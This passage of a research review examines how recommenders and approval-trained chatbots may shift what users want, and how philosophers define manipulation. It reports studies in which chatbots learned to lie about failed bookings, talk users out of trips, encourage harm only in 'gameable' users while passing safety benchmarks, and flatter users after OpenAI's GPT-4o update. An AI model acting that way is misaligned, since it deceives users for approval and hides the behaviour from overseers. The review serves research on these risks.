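In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered. Each point of change in the prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 points. Such ratings usually become training data, so the system learns partly from its own predictions. Suppose it predicts 4 for a joke that a reader would otherwise rate 3. After seeing the prediction, she rates the joke about 3.35, so the prediction appears to be off by about 0.65 points when it was off by 1.

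If the system shows her 3.35 for a similar joke next time, she will rate it about 3.12, so an accidental error fades as the loop repeats. But if the owner deliberately adds a point to the system's latest estimate every time, her ratings will settle about half a point too high.

### Experiments on real feeds

Recent field experiments come closer to measuring lasting change, though in political attitudes more than in tastes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023.

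Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't detectably change.

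Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The feed affected whom people followed, which affected what they would see later, so this is much of the loop in a real system. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. But the people in the two halves of the experiment had chosen different feeds beforehand, so they may also have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.

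In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts in X's algorithmic feed during the 2024 American election campaign. For a week, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. In the experiment that moved them down, with 727 people, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In the experiment that moved them up, with 529 people, it fell by 2.5 points. The researchers ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know whether the change lasted.

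A longer experiment found that small effects can persist while the altered feed is in place. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months with 9,386 people. The rankings promoted, for example, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Together they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. They were delivered through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such rankings itself.

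Neither experiment suggests that showing people hostile posts reliably increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement in either direction, and the hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. These figures don't separate the appeal of the new posts from any effect of having changed the people who read them, and the incentive for a recommender that optimizes for the long run to change people depends on that second effect.

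*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and rewards for engagement together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This supports the claim that the choice of a ranking's objective matters, but it doesn't show a system learning to change what people want so that they click more later.

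### Whether deployed systems have learned to do this

No study appears to have shown a deployed recommender learning to shift people's preferences because doing so increases engagement. X's algorithm may promote conservative activists because people click on their posts, because of choices the company made, or because users who come to share those views click more afterwards. Only the last would be user tampering, and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations. A platform could partly test this by training the same recommender with and without credit for later engagement, then comparing the two versions' effects on users. Outside researchers can't run this comparison with a browser extension.

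Click records alone wouldn't show whether a recommender has changed someone's tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a recommender that rarely shows someone a type of content learns little about whether she likes it. If a temporary campaign shows her more of it and she responds well, the system updates its estimate and keeps showing it after the campaign ends. Her clicks and her feed have both changed, but she may have liked that content all along.

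Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, now rewards its recommender for broadening how people use the site. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and for uses "beyond a user's established interests". In tests on live users, these rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed them in several parts of the site. Someone who comes for recipes and ends up planning a garden may have had a dormant preference of the kind Simonson describes, or the feed may have given her a new one, but the recommender's rewards count both cases as a success.

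## Chatbots trained on approval, and their measured effects on people

A recommender system has to infer from clicks whether it has pleased someone, but a chatbot's users can say so with a thumbs up. These ratings are an attractive training signal because companies can collect them for free and they show what customers like. But training on them also rewards anything else that makes users approve, including a change in what users ask for.

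Few studies have both trained a chatbot on approval and measured its effects on real people. Researchers who train chatbots on approval to see what the chatbots learn have mostly used simulated users, while those who measure effects on real people have mostly told the chatbots what to promote.

### Learning from simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated user feedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, other language models played the users and rated their conversations with the chatbot. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the researchers used the updated chatbot in the next round. They tried this in four settings.

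| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the harms, so that more users try it |
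| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some conversations in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned to give harmful replies.

In the therapy setting, users already wanted someone to approve of the drugs, so the chatbot didn't need to change their wishes. It served that wish over any they might have had on reflection. The booking setting is closer to the worry that a system will encourage preferences that are easy to satisfy. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot sometimes asked questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who decides to stay at home is easier to satisfy than one who still needs a ticket. The chatbot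 learned to discourage travel without being told to, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs down.

The advice setting also rewarded the chatbot for steering undecided people towards one option, but Williams and colleagues had designed it so that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. They call this unrealistic.

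Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who would reward harmful encouragement, whom they called "gameable", and users who would not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

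Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training. When the researchers asked a similar chatbot to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

They tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each training round, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The second was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and talk users out of them instead. A filter can detect a false statement more easily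 than an attempt to discourage a user by asking about the weather.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce steering that nobody intended. It can't show how often real users would reward that steering, because language models supplied all the ratings. The researchers also rewarded the chatbot only for conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase noticeably.

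### When approval leads to less harm

Later work found that the result depends on the model, the setting and the training method. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies to those users became than its replies to the others.

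In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and exploitation. In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited these users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. In further experiments, the reversal depended on features of the settings, such as whether the chatbot played a therapist and whether it had to infer from a user's writing style that the user was gameable. Larger models may be better at that inference.

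In therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings with fairly harmless replies, perhaps by improving their tone or tailoring the advice. So a user who would reward encouragement to drink may also reward a kind reply that doesn't encourage it. Training then need not favour the harmful reply, provided the model also produces the kind one during training.

The training method affects which replies a model learns to give. Williams and colleagues took 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best-rated and the ten worst-rated, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training mostly reinforced what the model already tended to say. They argue that this lets a model's earlier safety training act as a buffer, and that developers lose this buffer if they train the model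 on replies it didn't write. Their models are small by current standards, and the results reversed between settings, which is a reason not to extrapolate to larger models.

Other researchers have had more success with remedies, though for a somewhat different problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Eshuijs and colleagues, studied models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. More varied safety training reduced the wider misbehaviour. So did "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. These remedies limit the spread of bad behaviour between tasks, but they may do less about a chatbot that flatters the users whose approval it is trained to win.

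Developers could also change when people give their approval. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an interaction before collecting feedback, so a user would rate the booking assistant after finding out at the airport that there was no ticket. Hindsight would help less with a user who had stayed at home because of the weather and was glad of it. As with Carroll and colleagues' final reward, the system would already have influenced the person giving the rating.

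The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports mixed success in training against manipulation. One difficulty it raises is that developers would have to choose between what users want in the moment and what users say they want after reflection.

### Approval from real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

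OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly explains the update's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

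This is the best-known case of approval apparently pushing a deployed chatbot in a direction its developer didn't intend, though OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The trial could not have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, and a chatbot that has learned to win those ratings should score well on them.

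OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also reward lasting changes in what satisfies them, for the same reason that a longer horizon can lead a recommender to convert Bob.

Meta has published a cleaner experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people leave on only about 0.1% of replies from the company's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to the prediction. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

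The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version that ignored hearts, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. At the usual rate, 28% is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation. The reward model sometimes lowered the scores of justified refusals because people rarely react warmly to them.

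Random assignment makes this good evidence that training a chatbot on approval changes it in ways that win more approval from real people. But the researchers counted heart reactions, which don't show whether the chatbot changed what people believe or want. Someone might give a heart just because they enjoyed a friendlier goodbye.

### A changed choice, belief or preference

Suppose the woman with the job offer talks to her assistant and then decides to go. The conversation may have changed a belief, by persuading her that rents in the new city are low. It may have changed a preference, so that she cares less about her choir. Or she may have had no firm view and followed the suggestion, in which case the conversation changed her choice and perhaps nothing else. Asking her again after correcting any false beliefs, or a month later, would help to tell these apart.

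In most experiments on chatbots and choice, researchers tell the chatbot to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book that they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which isn't a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% did.

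The instruction therefore mattered far more than the chat format. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the figure only to 55.5%, again not a significant difference. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure to 40.7%, but also made the steering harder to notice. Success was most closely associated with how the chatbot presented the other books, such as by attaching caveats or describing them flatly, which probably made readers less likely to construct a preference for them.

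Readers' choices clearly changed. To find out whether readers valued their books, the researchers offered each of them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot had created "genuine conviction". That conclusion seems too strong, because the offer tested whether readers preferred the book to a dollar, not whether they preferred it to the book they would otherwise have picked. Someone who would happily read any of five novels would keep whichever one the chatbot had promoted.

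The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among readers the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. So most of those who had kept their book kept it again. Some of those who changed their minds may have disliked being manipulated more than they disliked the book. Offering a free swap for a book that wasn't sponsored would have been more informative.

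### Persuading people to take the worse fund

A similar experiment used a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to invest a fixed amount six times in one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units each time, the share of each payment that survives the fees, before any gains or losses, is:

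Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

Both amounts then grow or shrink with the same index, so B pays about 2% more whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units, the same calculation favours A. People chose how much to invest before they saw the exact fees. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then promoted the fund the researchers had randomly assigned it. The table shows how many people picked the better fund. With no advice, 63.7% of people picked it.

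| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Telling people that the bank might profit from their choice made no detectable difference. The chatbot had more influence than lay advisers in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice.

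People who invest to make money don't prefer a fund that always pays less, so the chatbot most likely changed their beliefs about which fund paid more. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, these choices are mistakes that a system learning people's preferences could safely discard. Knowing which fund was better gave people limited protection. Among those for whom B was better, 87.7% picked it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted A.

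The experiment thus measures harm more cleanly than the one with books, but provides less evidence about preferences. In both experiments, the chatbot had explicit instructions to promote something. A chatbot's success at following such instructions shows how much influence it could have, but not whether it would learn to use that influence to earn a reward.

### Opinions after writing with AI

An AI system can also influence people while they put their own views into words. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote a short essay on a public issue while a program suggested phrases that they could accept with a key press. The researchers had told the program which side to favour.

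In the first experiment, people who saw suggestions in favour of standardised tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and those who wrote unaided didn't. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

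Attitudes to fracking combine beliefs about its effects with preferences about what matters, and these experiments don't separate the two. They also don't establish why the attitudes changed. One possibility the researchers mention is that the suggestions made one side's arguments easier to recall, much as query theory would predict. If so, people might return to their old opinions within a week. Another possibility is that people inferred their views from what they had written, in which case the change might last longer. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the results can't distinguish a constructed preference from an induced preference shift.

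### Wanting to talk to an AI again

The experiments closest to measuring a changed preference asked people whom they would rather confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, and told the partner to be supportive. People rated the AI above the human only if they had originally chosen an AI.

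Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted. It arose mainly because the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46% among people who talked to a human, while it barely rose, from 68% to 70%, among those who talked to an AI. The questions before and after weren't identical, but talking to a stranger seems to have made people more willing to confide in strangers, while talking to an AI left a fairly high preference for AI almost unchanged. The AI therefore appears to have raised people's preference for AI when compared with a human conversation, but to have had little effect when compared with no conversation.

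People who had wanted to talk to a human but got an AI also changed their beliefs, finding it much more supportive than they had expected. Some of them may have learned what talking to an AI is like without coming to care about anything new, which would fit Simonson's idea of dormant preferences.

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The table shows the share who would choose each partner for talking about personal issues, and people could choose both.

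| Topics | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The free-choice group's results complicate Shi and colleagues' summary that this shift occurs only when conversations turn personal. The group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, although only about a tenth of its conversations involved emotional support. Its fall in preference for a human was not significantly different from the non-personal group's.

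These are the only changes in this group of experiments that built up over weeks of use, and nobody had told ChatGPT to get people to confide in it. But people reported what they would choose, not whom they then turned to, and the researchers didn't ask again after a month without the chatbot. The results also don't show that training on any reward caused ChatGPT to have this effect.

People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end of the study, even after accounting for their initial preferences. Training on approval might encourage this validation. If validation makes people prefer AI, and those people then give more approval, training could select for that change in preference. However, people who were growing to like ChatGPT may have shared more of their feelings and so received more validation.

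### An experiment that would join the evidence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy, meaning how well the manipulation works on people. Tests with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback give some evidence about propensity, and tests with a chatbot instructed to sell a book give some evidence about efficacy. To connect the two, researchers would need to measure how people are affected by steering that a model learned through reward.

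Meta's experiment randomly assigned users to versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly they were trained on approval. Shi and colleagues' trial asked people what they wanted before and after weeks of use. A combined experiment would do both. Someone other than the chatbot would have to ask the questions, framing them in several ways, and ask them again some weeks after people had stopped using the chatbot. The researchers would also need to measure beliefs separately and correct any false ones before asking about preferences.

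Even a lasting difference between the groups could be a side effect of a friendlier tone. To show that training favors such a difference, the researchers would have to find that the changed people give more approval. They could ask everyone to rate the same set of replies at the end. If people who had spent a month with the approval-trained version gave those replies more hearts, and this increase correlated with the change in their preferences, then a chatbot would plausibly get more approval in training by changing people's preferences.

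Sample size needn't be a problem. If a quarter of one group preferred AI for personal matters, detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 3,500 people per group. In Meta's test, each version of the chatbot received at least a million prompts. Ethics are a bigger obstacle. Williams and colleagues cite ethics and cost as reasons for not using real people in settings such as drug use. The experiment could instead use travel plans or hobbies, where a convenient preference does little harm. Companies already test approval-trained chatbots on their users, so they would mainly need to start asking those users what they want.

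## When choosing a question becomes manipulation

Such an experiment could show that a chatbot had learned to change what people want, but not whether it had manipulated them. Influence alone doesn't prove manipulation, because every question has some frame. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Even if she gives both figures, she has to give one first. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, accepts that nobody can describe a risk without framing it, but adds that "framing is not the same as manipulation".

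Some defenders of nudges go further and see nothing manipulative in choosing a frame deliberately, since the patient will hear one frame or another anyway. Robert Noggle answers them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. If Jones deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival is late for the interview, the crowding is no excuse. The analogy isn't perfect, because Jones could have stood still and left the bumping to chance, while an assistant that asks a question has to choose some words. But it suggests that we need to know why the assistant chose them.

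### One question, four reasons for asking it

Suppose the assistant asks the woman with the job offer, "What would you regret losing?" She says she would rather stay, and the assistant declines the job, though a question about gains would have led her to go. Here are four possible reasons for the question:

- Coin toss: the assistant picked one of the two questions at random.
- Stable question: the developer found that people who are asked about losses more often give the same answer a week later.
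- Cheap question: declining a job is less work than arranging a move, so the assistant learned in training to ask about losses.
- Disclosed question: the assistant has the same reason as with the cheap question, but it tells her so first, and adds that people more often decide to go when it asks about gains. She stays anyway.

Apart from the disclosure, the conversations are identical, so nobody could tell the reasons apart by reading them.

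### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's ability to choose, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but in both cases she knows what is happening. A manipulated person doesn't, so she acts on someone else's reasons while thinking they are her own. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, uses a similar definition, in which the system's objective is hidden from the user.

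Sunstein had objected that it is hard to say what must be disclosed, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers correctly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed those officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would have been hidden.

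The woman presumably assumes that her assistant chooses questions to find out what she wants. The stable question roughly fits that assumption, but the cheap one doesn't. On this view, manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, so the coin toss isn't manipulation. The disclosed question isn't either, because nothing is hidden.

Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can happen in the open. One of his examples, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion. Susser and colleagues think such cases are coercion if the person can't resist and persuasion by bad reasons if the person can. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, a woman who sees through the assistant's question hasn't been manipulated, even though the assistant would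 have acted the same way if she hadn't. On that view, regulators might prefer teaching users to spot tricks over stopping companies from using them.

Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also defining a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Asking the cheap question could be such a practice whether or not this woman sees through it. Disclosure poses a harder problem for their view, because it can remove the secrecy without removing the effect, as warnings and labels did in the e-book experiment.

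### Bypassing or subverting reason

Other definitions concern what the influence does to a person's reasoning, for example whether it "bypasses" it. Taken literally, "bypassing" covers little besides subliminal advertising and hypnosis, and it doesn't fit the woman, who clearly did some reasoning when she thought about her choir. If the term covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, it includes dressing up for an interview.

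Sunstein's broad definition of manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He applies it to several ways of framing a choice. An official might tell households that they will lose $1,000 a year if they don't save energy, rather than that they will gain $1,000 if they do. Sunstein thinks this probably isn't manipulation, because people can still work out the overall effect. He is harsher on banks that sold costly overdraft programmes with the message "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Both messages exploit people's dislike of losses, but the banks were trying to alarm customers for their own profit and to the customers' detriment.

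He also describes a doctor who says that a drug halves the risk of a stroke, when it reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. He considers this at least mildly manipulative. People in a household can restate a loss of $1,000 as a gain of $1,000 for themselves, but a patient can't work out the original risk from the word "halves". The woman's position is somewhere between the two, because nothing stops her from thinking about the salary and the sea, but the question gives her no reason to.

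By these standards, the cheap question looks manipulative and the stable one doesn't. But the word "respect" is vague. Susser and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Sunstein's definition because it depended on whether an influence "sufficiently" engages a person's capacity to reflect, and deciding how much is sufficient requires a value judgment.

Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account, is that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, too much attention to something that matters less, or a choice against their better judgement. If the woman had a settled view that her career matters more than her choir, the question she was asked may have led her to pay too much attention to the choir. But if she formed her preference while answering, there was no correct balance of attention for her to get wrong.

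A defender could say that her mistake was instead to believe that the assistant was asking for her benefit, and that because she trusted it, she didn't think to ask herself about gains. This preserves the verdict on the cheap question, but it relies on the assistant's hidden motive, so the account is then close to that of Susser and colleagues.

### Indifference to her reasons

Klenk's own definition has two parts. A manipulator

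1. aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

A manipulator can therefore use good arguments. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. She is still manipulating them, because she doesn't care whether the arguments help them see what they have reason to do.

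In the same essay, Klenk restates the definition so that it doesn't require intentions. To count as manipulation, an influence must have a function, such as keeping people watching videos, and the aim of revealing reasons must play no part in explaining why the system uses that method. This definition fits a trained assistant that asks the easy question because doing so led to higher scores, since the woman's reasons played no part in that.

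Disclosure doesn't change why the assistant chose the question, so the disclosed question is also manipulation, unless the assistant added the disclosure to help her see both sides. The stable question is harder to classify because it depends on why the developer wanted stable answers. It isn't manipulation if the developer wanted them because they suggest that people have thought about their reasons, but it may be if the developer wanted them because a reward model fits them more easily.

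Klenk accepts that his definition covers a lot of ordinary selling and risks classifying too much generative AI as manipulative. He also doesn't think everything it covers is wrong. A company could therefore agree that its assistant is manipulative in Klenk's sense and still have a defence.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four factors that a definition of manipulation might use, but they don't settle on one definition. They also ask how researchers could measure each factor.

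A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the assistant's question to the woman's answer, to the work that answer requires, and to the reward, the assistant has an incentive to control her answer. The same path may exist in the coin toss case, where the assistant doesn't act on the incentive.

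In the paper's sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require a mind like a person's. One stricter definition that the paper reviews requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. An assistant that asks about losses out of habit might not foresee the result. But the habit is systematic, and the intent factor is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents.

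Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her doesn't measure it reliably, because people misunderstand how these systems work and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't agree. Coercion seems the wrong label for the disclosed question, since she could object to the assistant's motive and still be free to take the job.

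Harm is the hardest to establish. The cited definition says an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this, we have to decide what the assistant would have done instead. If it had asked about gains, she would have gone, but nobody knows whether going would have made her better off.

The table shows which of the four cases count as manipulation under each criterion. The last row uses the strictest definition these factors allow, which requires all four factors.

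| Criterion | Coin toss | Stable question | Cheap question | Disclosed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Causing a mistake (Noggle) | No | No | If she makes one | If she makes one |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | No | Only if it harms her | Only if it harms her | No |

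Under the strict definition, only harm distinguishes the stable question from the cheap one, because training on stable answers also creates an incentive, and the woman is equally unaware of it. The coin toss doesn't count as manipulation under any of the criteria, even though it decided her future just as much as the cheap question did. The criteria concern the asker's conduct, so an assistant can not count as manipulative under any of them and still determine which preference a person ends up with.

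### Would the asker have chosen it anyway?

Klenk suggests applying his view in practice by comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. In the woman's case, this requires knowing which question best reveals her reasons, which is the point in dispute. A narrower test is whether, all else being equal, the asker would still have chosen the question if the answer it tends to produce were no easier to satisfy. The coin toss and the stable question pass this test, but the question chosen because its answer is easier to satisfy fails, with or without disclosure.

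We can only guess how a salesperson would have behaved on a different commission, but with an AI system we can find out. A developer could make both answers equally rewarding, train the assistant again and count its questions. Suppose it asks about losses in 80% of conversations when staying is cheaper and in 50% when the rewards are equal. The lower cost then accounts for 30 percentage points. If the wording sways 22% of people, as in later studies of the disease problem, the share of users who get a different decision because of the cost is

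0.30 × 0.22 = 0.066, or about 66 in every 1,000

The auditor has to retrain the assistant after changing the costs. Otherwise, the assistant might keep asking about losses because of its earlier training and appear to pass.

This test is especially useful when preferences are constructed, because it doesn't require knowing what the woman really wants. It also doesn't depend on what the assistant intends or what she notices. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which chatbots with only a hidden objective shifted choices about as much as chatbots that also had a list of psychological tactics. That is a reason to examine what a system gains as well as search its messages for known tricks.

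But careless designers pass the test too easily. Suppose a designer copies the question about losses from another product without checking how it affects people's answers. Cost played no part in the decision, yet users stay just as often as they would with the cheap question. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, thinks people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. The test can catch some carelessness if we apply it to the whole company. If managers compare several versions of the assistant and keep the most profitable, the question may be there because of its cost, even though no designer thought about cost.

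Benevolent steering also passes. A designer who believes people are happier near their friends would ask about losses even if staying were no cheaper. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation if it were hidden. In their example, your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking, that you worry about your weight, and that you agree you shouldn't drink. Without telling you why, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. You did what you thought best, but you would feel manipulated if you learned of the plan. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, although many think a good enough result can justify it.

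Under a broader test, a question is manipulative if the asker wouldn't have chosen it had it favoured neither answer. This test would count the benevolent designer as manipulative, but also a maths tutor that chooses exercises because they change what pupils believe. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a tutor would be useless if it didn't influence anyone, and that a pupil can ask for this influence. The test therefore needs an exception for influence that a person has knowingly requested.

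The narrow test can also raise false alarms. A travel assistant may ask about trains with free seats before full ones because those requests are easier to satisfy, and a customer who wants to get home will be grateful. An asker can also pass the test by having a second reason that would have been enough by itself. If the question about losses produces answers that are both easier to satisfy and more stable, the developer can truthfully say that they would have chosen it for stability alone. It is simpler to let someone with no stake in the answer choose the wording, as some countries do with referendum questions.

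### When the judge is part of the result

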